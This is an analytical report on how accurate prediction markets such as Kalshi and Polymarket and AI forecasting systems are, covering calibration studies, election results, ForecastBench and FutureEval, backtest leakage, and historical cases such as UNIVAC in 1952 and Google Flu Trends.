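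Diercks and colleagues found no significant departure from an even spread for core inflation and interest rates. For headline inflation and unemployment, a calibrated market would produce patterns this uneven only 3 to 6 times in a hundred (*p*-values between 0.03 and 0.06), both on the day and four weeks ahead. Low inflation and low unemployment happened slightly more often than prices implied. Prices had therefore somewhat overstated the risk of high inflation and high unemployment, as one would expect if some traders were buying insurance against bad times. Diercks and colleagues reasonably call the probabilities "fairly well calibrated", but a few dozen releases would reveal only large miscalibration.

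*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses far more data, covering 46,282 Kalshi contracts of all kinds on 12,403 events from 2021 to April 2025. The abstract mentions over 300,000 contracts, but that is the number of prices, taken daily over at most the last ten days before closing and counting both sides of each contract.

They found that higher prices do go with more likely events, and that prices become more accurate as closing approaches. But cheap contracts win too rarely. People who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a line to the results, before fees:

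average profit in cents = −1.74 + 0.034 × price in cents

Buyers of a contract priced at 5 cents lose about 1.6 cents on average, so the event happens about 3.4% of the time. At 95 cents they gain about 1.5 cents, which implies a 96.5% chance. The line for economic contracts alone gives about 4% and 97%. An error of one or two points matters a great deal to a bettor, but rarely to a finance ministry looking at a price of 60 or 70 cents.

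The bias matters more for rare disasters. The line can't be used for the cheapest contracts, because it implies a negative probability at 1 cent. But buyers of these contracts lose around 60% of their money on average, which suggests that the prices are at least double the true chance. An agency that reads a 3-cent contract as a 3% risk of war or a bank failure may be preparing for something with a chance of about 1%.

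The size of the correction also depends on the subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that prices of political contracts on both Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply. Bürgi and colleagues found the same bias in most categories, but in politics it was weaker and not statistically significant. They looked only at the last ten days of trading, which may explain the difference. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, institutions should not automatically apply a correction estimated on one kind of contract to another.

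Kalshi's own researchers reported better results in August 2026. Across 2.3 million bets, they found a Brier score of 0.02 just before closing and about 0.09 three months earlier, which Hoffman describes as on par with superforecasters. But the score depends on how nearly settled the questions were as well as how good the traders are. A calibrated forecaster would score 0.02 on any set of questions where every event has a 2% or 98% chance, and many contracts are about that close to settled by the last day. In the study by Bürgi and colleagues, two-thirds of the prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. Comparing Kalshi with superforecasters would require scoring both on the same questions on the same dates.

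### Elections

Much of prediction markets' reputation comes from the 2024 presidential election, when they favoured Donald Trump while many polls showed a toss-up. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that every market-based forecast of the national race scored better than every model based on polls. Kalshi also beat all the models in the state and Senate races.

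The national comparison uses daily scores, but they all depend on a single outcome, so whichever source gave Trump the highest probability on a given day got the best score for that day. The study also calculates the return for a trader who trusts a model's probabilities and buys one contract a day, at the market's price, on the side the model favours. On control of the House of Representatives, a trader using FiveThirtyEight's model would have made 32 cents per dollar against Kalshi and 40 cents against Polymarket. The markets therefore did better on the presidency but worse on the House in the same election.

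Several surprises in 2026 damaged the markets' reputation. In August, both exchanges gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, and she lost by less than half a percentage point. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied that "5% is not 0%" (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). Earlier, both exchanges had given Spencer Pratt about a 75% chance of reaching the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, and he came third. Kalshi gave Representative Thomas Massie a similar chance of winning his Kentucky primary, which he lost.

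One upset does not refute a 95% forecast. A list of upsets is not much better as evidence, because critics choose the cases after seeing the results. A proper test would measure the share of all candidates priced near 95% who lost. In the Wisconsin primary, polls had also pointed to an easy win for Hong. *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* (Yglesias, 2026) argued in September that the markets seemed to add little to the polls. Traders read polls, so an institution that consults both markets and polls does not have two fully independent sources.

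The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 were the largest test so far, with more than $1.48 billion wagered according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists the final probabilities of a Democratic majority, including those from his own company's model:

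| Source | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (model) | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist (model) | 92–93% | about 50% |

The two markets finished behind the best models and ahead of the others. Morris adds that his model beat Kalshi on control of both chambers on all 95 days from 1 August. The model was more confident in the Democrats throughout, and the Democrats won, so the 95 days amount to far fewer than 95 separate successes. If the Democrats had narrowly failed to take the Senate, all 95 days would have counted in Kalshi's favour on that chamber.

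Individual races provide more outcomes, although a national swing moves many of them together. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports a New York Times analysis of these races, which found that the markets did no better than the forecasting models for most of the campaign. The markets did better near election day, when polls and forecasts were out of date. This is plausible, because traders can react to news after the last poll. However, there was also the least time left then to use the markets' better forecasts.

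Other comparisons had different results. Williams (2026) found in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that markets largely beat late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. But polls measure how people intend to vote, so it would be fairer to compare markets with a model that turns polls into probabilities. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate, but one can't tell whether that is impressive without knowing how many of the races were safe seats.

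Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared them with Polymarket's on 16 Senate races. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better), and the superforecasters stayed ahead whichever way the undecided Alaska race went. In the five races where the article gives both final probabilities, they typically differed by about eight percentage points. If that holds for all 16 races, luck could typically move the gap between the scores by up to 0.02, even if the races were independent. That is more than the superforecasters' lead of 0.015. Both also missed the Democratic win in South Carolina, which the superforecasters gave a 30% chance and Polymarket 26%.

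### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

The exchanges mainly argue that their markets can be trusted because large sums of money attract informed traders. The critical survey in Asterisk tested this on Kalshi and Polymarket. Its author started with about 194,000 markets, mostly from January 2024 to March 2026, and removed categories he considered useless, such as sports and cryptocurrency. He then sorted the rest with the help of an AI system and kept 6,797 markets that might inform someone's decision, of which 5,703 had been settled.

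He measured accuracy 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. He found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. He suggests that popular short-term questions may attract less informed traders, or that a few people may be betting most of the money.

The author's AI forecasting company, FutureSearch, supplied the tools for the sorting, and he ends by predicting that people will come to prefer AI forecasters to markets. His commercial interest is a reason for caution, but the study by Bürgi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They divided Kalshi's contracts into five groups by trading volume and found that cheap contracts in every group won less often than their prices implied. The bias was largest in the group with the least trading, but among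 the other four, more trading did not clearly reduce it. Larger individual bets did not clearly reduce it either, and the group with the largest average bets had one of the strongest biases.

Comparisons between exchanges are harder to interpret. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 elections. In that study, 78% of Kalshi's markets and 67% of Polymarket's pointed to the right outcome. PredictIt, a much smaller exchange that limits how much each person can stake, did better than both. However, the exchanges offered different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

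Very thin trading does seem to make forecasts less accurate. Kalshi had good results in 2024, but not in its markets on individual House districts, which were open for only six days and attracted little money. Its thinly traded COVID-19 contracts also had several large misses besides the German one described earlier. Requiring a minimum amount of trading is therefore sensible, but nobody has shown what the minimum should be, and millions of dollars beyond it don't guarantee a better forecast.

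Volume is also a poor guide to how many people are behind a price. *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*, an August 2026 briefing by the advocacy group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, reported that 1% of the accounts betting on the midterms on Polymarket held 68% of the money. A few well-informed people can set a good price, but even when nobody is trying to distort it, their mistakes do not cancel out as a large crowd's might.

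Asterisk's figures also show how unevenly the trading is spread across the questions that institutions might care about:

| Purpose | Markets | Total trading | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Geopolitical risks were the largest category |
| Predicting policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | $288 million on a US government shutdown |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85% on US interest rates |
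| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Two-thirds on the Epstein files |

Interest rates attract plenty of trading, but futures and surveys already cover them well. Prediction markets could add more on subjects with few existing forecasts, such as tariffs. Asterisk counts 196 tariff markets with $144 million of trading and considers their forecasts novel and accurate. Health and climate questions attract few traders. The growth of the exchanges has not solved this problem, since the useful markets stopped becoming more accurate in early 2025. Median trading in markets for interpreting news fell from $49,000 to $13,000 that year.

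### An accurate market that closed

In 2002, before Kalshi existed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank launched Economic Derivatives, a market where financial firms could trade on forthcoming figures such as the monthly change in American payrolls. The economists Refet Gürkaynak and Justin Wolfers turned its prices into probabilities and compared the market's average forecast with a survey of professional forecasters, much as Diercks and colleagues later did with Kalshi. The market was about as accurate as the survey, and somewhat better at predicting how financial markets would react to surprises in the data. Its probabilities were also well calibrated.

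It closed anyway. An exchange earns its money from trading, so it earns nothing from a central bank that only reads its prices. Economic contracts are a small part of Kalshi's business, and it could drop some of them without losing much revenue, however accurate they have been. A central bank that starts using Kalshi's inflation forecasts would therefore be unwise to cancel its survey of economists.

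## How accurate are AI forecasters, and what can tests tell us before they are used?

The best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best human forecasters in the two main live tests, in which the organisers record every forecast before anyone knows the outcome. In 2025, a team of professionals easily beat the best AI forecasters. But both tests are too small to rank the leaders, and many of their questions are unlike those a central bank or ministry would ask.

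### The two main live tests

ForecastBench compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from data on armed conflicts, economies, share prices and Wikipedia. The rest are "market questions", taken from Polymarket and three other forecasting platforms.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so luck could easily explain the gap between it and the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove equality, and the DeepMind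 system may well be somewhat worse. The institute thinks the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The comparison is indirect, because the AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since been settled. AI systems have answered up to 3,076 market questions from other rounds. To allow for differences in difficulty, ForecastBench measures everyone against the market price on the day the forecasts were due:

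adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score on the same questions

A negative adjusted score means that a forecaster beat the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public code and data, reports a Brier score of 0.0830 for the superforecasters and 0.1003 for the market, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220, slightly better.

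This adjustment works only if the market was about as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If traders have improved, perhaps by using AI themselves, an AI forecaster that beats the market by 0.0173 today is better than the superforecasters were in 2024. If the newer markets are worse, the AI forecaster is worse than the superforecasters were. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time.

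The published index can also mislead anyone who compares scores from different dates. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. It fell because the index adds the average difficulty of all the questions back to the adjusted score, and the questions had become harder.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct test, called FutureEval, in which people and AI forecasters ("bots") answer the same questions at nearly the same time. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked a team of ten bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered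 in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave that outcome 50%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it 41%, and a score of −0.26 means that they gave it 49.9%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
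|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is negligible, but the true difference could be about six points in either team's favor. The improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is far too large to be luck.

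An institution that buys one AI forecaster gets less accurate forecasts than it would from a team of ten. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team does not always help, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

Bots have also done well in Metaculus's open tournaments. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in its Summer Cup, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, though he regards these tournaments as "more like exhibition results" than strict tests.

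Trading profits are weaker evidence of accuracy. Alexander met a founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. People are less likely to report losses, and profits depend on how much a trader stakes as well as on accuracy. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six general-purpose models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money on Kalshi.

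### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the ForecastBench announcement, objects that ForecastBench compared constantly improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

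Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but both points are sound. They don't apply to FutureEval, where the professionals make new forecasts each season and can discuss the questions. In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and noted that the professionals had won every season "by a large margin". The spring results came out in September and the summer results in December, and the professionals no longer have a large margin. However, they are not the same people as Good Judgment's superforecasters, so the best way to settle the matter would be a new match on ForecastBench, which the institute planned for autumn 2026.

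### Beating the market or copying it

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Submitting that price unchanged earns a respectable score, which Dominus calls the "copier line". In August 2026 the copier line was 70.9 on the index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Three-quarters of the leaderboard's 273 entries scored no higher than the copier line.

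The market price accounts for nearly all the apparent skill of simpler systems. ForecastBench tests its own basic models with and without access to the price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on market questions, barely above the score for always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, which is still lower than the score for simply repeating the price.

Dominus also tested 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median, against the market. After correcting for the large number of tests, he found 442 significantly worse than the market and none significantly better. The scores he tested use the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price in the forecasters' prompt and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084). A forecaster could therefore improve on the price it was shown and still score worse than the market, so Dominus is too harsh when he describes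 the result as losing to the price they had been shown.

The correction is also severe for Cassi and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out before Dominus began. Tested on their own, they beat the market with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The best AI forecaster therefore probably adds information that the market price lacks, while the great majority do not.

A forecast close to the market price may not have been copied from it, because two good forecasters should often agree. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

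When an AI forecaster copies other forecasts, the main risk for an institution is that it may count the same evidence twice. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test of an AI forecaster on Federal Reserve rate decisions since November 2024. The AI was about as accurate as the market, but in its rationale for the April 2026 meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A central bank that already follows futures and Kalshi would learn little from such a forecast, even if it was accurate.

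Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat the market in this test. In September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s. But the Fed held at most 14 scheduled meetings during the test period, and when a cut happens, forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. The test therefore cannot show that superforecasters have better judgement than the market, or that the AI does not.

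### Easier and harder questions

An AI forecaster that matches superforecasters on one set of questions can trail the market on another. The clearest example is the AIA Forecaster, built by a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater and described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Ten copies of a language model search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervising model looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to resolve them. A formula then moves the resulting probability away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities that are too close to 50%.

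The formula multiplies the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 70% into 81%. On ForecastBench, it improved the AI system's Brier score from 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110, to 0.1076. To check whether the formula gave their system an unfair advantage, Alur and colleagues also applied it to the superforecasters' answers, and the AI still scored better.

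They then built a harder test from 322 markets on politics, economics, finance and technology, all with at least 5,000 contracts traded. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106. These subjects are closer to what policymakers ask about, and a well-traded market is the alternative they would probably use. The test counts 1,610 forecasts, but that is five dates for each market, and all the markets closed within seven weeks. It therefore contains much less independent evidence than the total suggests. (A weighted average of the AI forecast and the price scored slightly better than either, at 0.106.)

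Both tests were backtests, run after the outcomes were known. Alur and colleagues also ran a small live test in August 2025, in which the system could not see market prices. On the 64 markets that closed within about ten days, it scored 0.1002 and the market scored 0.1111. They acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to tell which is more accurate. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, far worse than always answering 50%, which shows how much it depends on searching for news.

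### Why backtests mislead

A backtest can produce thousands of scored forecasts in a day, while a live test has to wait for events to happen. This makes backtests attractive for testing a source with no track record. The danger is leakage, when information from after the forecast date gets into the test.

One way answers can leak into a test is through search. Suppose a tester asks an AI forecaster to imagine that it is July 2024 and predict whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. The system searches for "Google stock price analysis" and finds an article saying that it did. Filtering by date does not reliably prevent this, because websites update old pages and search engines often get the dates wrong. Alur and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Paleka and co-authors, call enforcing the cutoff "a surprisingly challenging problem".

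They used a language model to flag search results containing later information, checked 502 results by hand, and estimated that about 1.65% of results leaked such information. The risk per question is higher, because a system with ten searching agents may see dozens of results for each one. With 50 results, the chance of at least one leak would be 56% if leaks were independent.

Leaks seem to have had little effect in this case. When Alur and colleagues replaced the answer to every heavily flagged question with 50%, the Brier score of a simplified version of the system rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. However, the flagging model missed 9 of the 25 leaks that the human check found, so the true effect could be somewhat larger.

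The choice of questions can also leak information. If a market on whether something will happen by 31 December pays out in May, the answer was almost certainly yes. A backtest of markets that closed in spring will contain many such questions, and a developer who tunes a system on them may teach it to expect surprising events to happen early.

Training data is the other main route, and it causes particular trouble with economic series. The training text of a model built in 2025 includes a great deal about the inflation of 2022. If someone asks the model to forecast inflation for June 2022 from what people knew in May, it may reason its way to the right figure or remember it. Even a vague memory that inflation surged that year would help. Collecting more past questions doesn't solve the problem, because skill and memory both produce good scores. Lopez-Lira and colleagues (2025) call this non-identification,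 meaning that no one can tell from the data which explanation is right.

Telling a model to forget what it knows does not work either, according to research cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026). It is better to test a model only on events after its training data ends, but this is easy to get wrong. The paper tested six models, without search, on 3,000 questions from settled Polymarket contracts, and treated everything settled from 30 June 2025 as new to the models. But by the paper's own dates, the training data of three of the four Claude models ended later than that, in one case in January 2026.

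Their results suggest that memory does not always inflate a score. The Claude models did no better on events from before the end of 2024, which they could have remembered, than on later ones. But prominent events, as measured by the amount of trading, were harder to forecast than the rest only among the later events. A backtest may therefore exaggerate a model's skill most on the prominent events that institutions care about.

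### When the model changes

If an institution waits for a live record instead, the developer will probably have replaced the model by the time the record is long enough. Detecting a 0.02 advantage in Brier score takes about 350 questions. A ministry that scores ten a month would need almost three years to collect them, and new models appear every few months. ForecastBench adds a new system to its main leaderboard after 50 days, but even then, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay in that quarter as more results come in.

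Some track records combine results from several forecasters under one name. Metaculus lets developers change the model or prompts during a FutureEval season. Cassi's system also changed between January and July 2026.

A newer model isn't always a better forecaster. Metaculus runs bots that use the same prompt with different models. In spring 2026, its GPT-5.1 bot scored 11.3 and its bot with the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, although the difference could be luck. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1, by 0.009 in Brier score. On 34 questions about geopolitics, the score worsened from 0.102 with Opus 4.1 to 0.229 with Opus 4.6. That is too few questions to establish the size of the change, but a foreign ministry that chose the older model for its record on such questions would want to know about it before switching.

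An old record is still useful, for three reasons. First, much of the procedure stays the same when the model changes. Search, repeated forecasts and averaging clearly help, and they matter more than they used to. A Metaculus bot with a simple prompt and a good model came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but the best such bot came 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

But some parts of a procedure correct for the faults of a particular model. The AIA Forecaster's final formula helps if the model hedges. If the next model is already well calibrated, the formula will turn a correct 70% into an overconfident 81%. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found leading models overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions, so it isn't safe to assume that a model hedges. An institution should recheck calibration whenever the model changes.

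AI forecasters as a group have improved greatly, but unevenly. They made no progress relative to the professionals over the first four seasons of FutureEval, then almost closed the gap by the next comparison. This trend is a reason to expect that future systems will be good on average, but it is little evidence about whether next month's update will be better at forecasting inflation.

Finally, an institution can look at results on *similar questions*. Li and colleagues found that each model's scores varied much more between subjects than the Claude models' overall scores varied from one another. A central bank may therefore learn more from an older version's record on inflation than from a new version's overall rank. But the best and worst subjects differed from model to model, so this evidence becomes less useful each time the model is replaced.

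An institution can compare the old and new versions of an AI forecaster before any outcomes are known by giving both the same open questions on the same day. If their probabilities are nearly always close, the old version's record is still a reasonable guide to the new one, but if they often differ by 20 percentage points, the new version needs its own record.

### Are these the questions that institutions ask?

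Some test questions resemble those that institutions need answered. FutureEval included a question on the average American petrol price in April 2026, which a central bank would want for its inflation forecast. ForecastBench draws many of its dataset questions from the same economic databases that central banks use. AI forecasters seem to be strongest on this kind of question. In July 2026, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in ForecastBench's early results for dataset questions. In the spring FutureEval, the bots beat the professional forecasters by 3.5 points on numerical questions and lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions, although Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

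Other questions have little to do with policy. Alur and colleagues mention chess ratings on ForecastBench and podcast rankings on Metaculus. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's market questions, which should require judgement about unusual events, include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Half of these market questions are also nearly settled, with a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A good average score on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict the outcome of a government crisis when that outcome is highly uncertain.

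AI forecasters may also do badly when events don't follow past patterns. According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Other subjects may be easier to forecast, but a finance ministry should not assume that a forecaster that was accurate in calm years will be accurate in a financial crisis.

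The biggest difference is that governments often want to know what would happen if they took some action, such as how likely a recession is if they raise tariffs. In about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions like this, and the forecasters did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that the systems have probably improved since but are still worse than top superforecasters. A new test is under way.

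Even a good conditional forecast may not answer the ministry's question. Governments may be more likely to raise tariffs when the economy is already weak, in which case recessions would follow tariffs more often even if tariffs did no harm. To isolate the tariff's effect, a forecaster must compare cases that are alike in every other important way. AI forecasters could in principle work through hundreds of such comparisons, which would be far more work than people could do. But nobody can check the answers in the usual way, because the ministry can only observe what follows the choice it makes. The institute's researchers are therefore experimenting with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. Until there is comparable evidence from real policies, a good score on ForecastBench or FutureEval is not a reason to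 trust an AI forecaster's estimate of what a tariff would do.

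## What happened when institutions took up earlier untested indicators?

Long before AI forecasters existed, institutions had to decide how far to trust other new forecast sources, including an election-night computer, flu estimates from web searches, pandemic models, economic indicators and an early prediction market. Some had no record when institutions began using them, and others went wrong despite decades of data.

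### UNIVAC on election night

For the 1952 presidential election, the television network CBS arranged for a UNIVAC, one of the first commercial computers, to forecast the result from early returns. Its maker, Remington Rand, badly underestimated the work. It hired the statistician Max Woodbury "for a few days" four weeks before the vote, and he finished his formulas only eight days before it. The computer had no track record, and according to *Battle of the Brains* (Chinoy, 2010), a dissertation about that election night, the team had no time to test the whole procedure on past elections.

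CBS did not rely much on the UNIVAC computer. The network wanted a spectacle as well as a forecast, and the console in its New York studio was a dummy whose lights ran on Christmas-tree flashers. The real computer, in Philadelphia, compared each state's early returns with that state's past votes. Its programmers assumed that states where counting had not started would swing as far from past trends as those where it had.

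Early in the evening, with about 3.4 million votes counted, UNIVAC forecast a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower. The final polls had pointed to a close race, so the team in Philadelphia did not believe the forecast and withheld it. They then reduced the weight that the program gave to the swing. The forecasts that went on air were much more cautious until shortly before midnight:

| Time | Eisenhower's electoral votes | Stevenson's electoral votes | Odds on Eisenhower |
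|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 or 9:15 (withheld) | 438 | 93 | 100 to 1 or more |
| About 10:30 | 314 | 217 | 3 or 4 to 1 |
| About 11:30 | 270 | 261 | 8 to 7 |
| About 11:45 | 424 | 107 | 100 to 1 or more |
| Final result | 442 | 89 | |

After midnight, Arthur Draper of Remington Rand told viewers that his team should have had "nerve enough to believe the machine". Bochannek (2012) writes in *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?* that it is unclear whether CBS or Remington Rand held the forecast back. Chinoy found no proof that CBS knew about the forecast, and the presenters seemed surprised and frustrated when none came.

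The computer's lead over the reporters in forecasting Eisenhower's landslide was probably small. In the University of Maryland's *The dawn of election night computer forecasting*, Chinoy calls the usual story, in which the machine was right and the humans were wrong, "cartoon-like." Accounts differ on whether the forecast appeared at 8:30 or 9:15, but at 8:30 CBS was showing only about 1.2 million votes, so 9:15 fits better. By then the Hartford Courant had long since called Connecticut for Eisenhower, and reporters were noticing his surprising strength in several other states. At about 9:35, the NBC commentator H. V. Kaltenborn predicted on television that Eisenhower would win.

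The forecast's accuracy was also partly luck. It gave Adlai Stevenson, the Democrat, five states with 93 electoral votes. He won nine states, and the five largest of those had only 57 electoral votes in total. If UNIVAC added up the states, at least 36 of the 93 votes it gave Stevenson were in states that Eisenhower won, and the states it wrongly gave Eisenhower nearly cancelled out that error.

The forecast had no track record, so the team had reason to doubt it. But they compared it with the older polls when they should have used the new results from Connecticut, which were easy to obtain. Remington Rand's staff looked for mistakes in the program and, when they found none, changed it until its answers looked more plausible.

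CBS used UNIVAC again for the congressional elections of 1954, and this time people trusted it too much. It first forecast a sweeping Democratic victory, because the model gave too much weight to large Democratic margins in two states that reported early. Later, because of a teletype operator's error, it forecast a Republican majority in the House of Representatives, but the Democrats won the House. The presenter Charles Collingwood had based his trust in UNIVAC on one earlier election. He told Time magazine that the experts had been wrong the last time, so he "decided to stick with the machine".

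NBC used a smaller computer in 1952 but none in 1954. The television critic of the New York Times mocked UNIVAC's errors in 1954. By 1962, after several more elections, he was calling the computers' projections "almost uncannily accurate".

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 with much better evidence. It used the number of related web searches to estimate the percentage of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. This was a nowcast, an estimate of a present quantity made before the official figure appears. Google's estimates took about a day, while the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one to two weeks.

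To build the model, Google's engineers compared the 50 million most common searches with CDC data from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that fitted best. They then tested it on the winter of 2007–08. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions, according to *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (2011).

This tested the method on new data, but the test had two weaknesses. First, with 50 million candidate searches and only about 1,150 data points to fit, many searches would match the flu data by chance. The engineers had to throw out searches about high-school basketball, which also peak in winter. Second, the test season was another ordinary winter, so it could not show how well the searches would track any other kind of outbreak.

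The next spring brought one. The swine flu pandemic reached the United States in April 2009, and Flu Trends almost completely missed its first wave. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, calculated that it picked up only 3% of the extra illness in the official data. They also compared the model's fit to past data with its results in later use. The table shows how much of the weekly variation in official figures its estimates could account for, where 1 is all of it:

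| Area | While fitting the model | In later use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 |

The choice of searches explains part of the failure. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that 48% of the search volume in the model was about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or their symptoms. Such searches had risen and fallen with the flu in past winters, but during the pandemic people made fewer of them than the amount of flu would have suggested. The outbreak had also begun in spring, when people with flu may search for different things.

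In September 2009 Google released a new model, fitted partly to data from the pandemic. It used about 160 searches, mostly about flu symptoms, and followed the autumn wave well. Cook and colleagues at Google and the CDC wrote that including a pandemic in the data gave them "added confidence" about future outbreaks.

The new model's worst failure came in the winter of 2012–13, when it estimated that 10.6% of visits at the peak were for flu-like illness. The official figure was 6.1%. The estimated peak was also three weeks late. Yet Flu Trends still accounted for 90% of the weekly variation in the official data that season, by the same measure as in the table. This measure doesn't account for scale, so a model that doubles every figure can get a perfect score, even though scale matters to a hospital deciding how many beds to keep free.

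Google blamed news coverage of a severe season, which could make healthy people search for flu. However, the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, so a brief panic cannot be the whole explanation. Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. Google reported in 2011 that it was suggesting related searches, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "cough". These changes could increase flu searches even if flu itself had not increased. The model relied on a fixed relationship between searches and illness, but Google's engineers kept changing how people searched.

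Many of the errors were avoidable, because one week's error was a good predictor of the next week's. A simple projection from old CDC figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. A model that combined the two and corrected for recent errors reduced the average to 0.23. The search data were therefore useful as an addition to the official figures, but a poor replacement for them.

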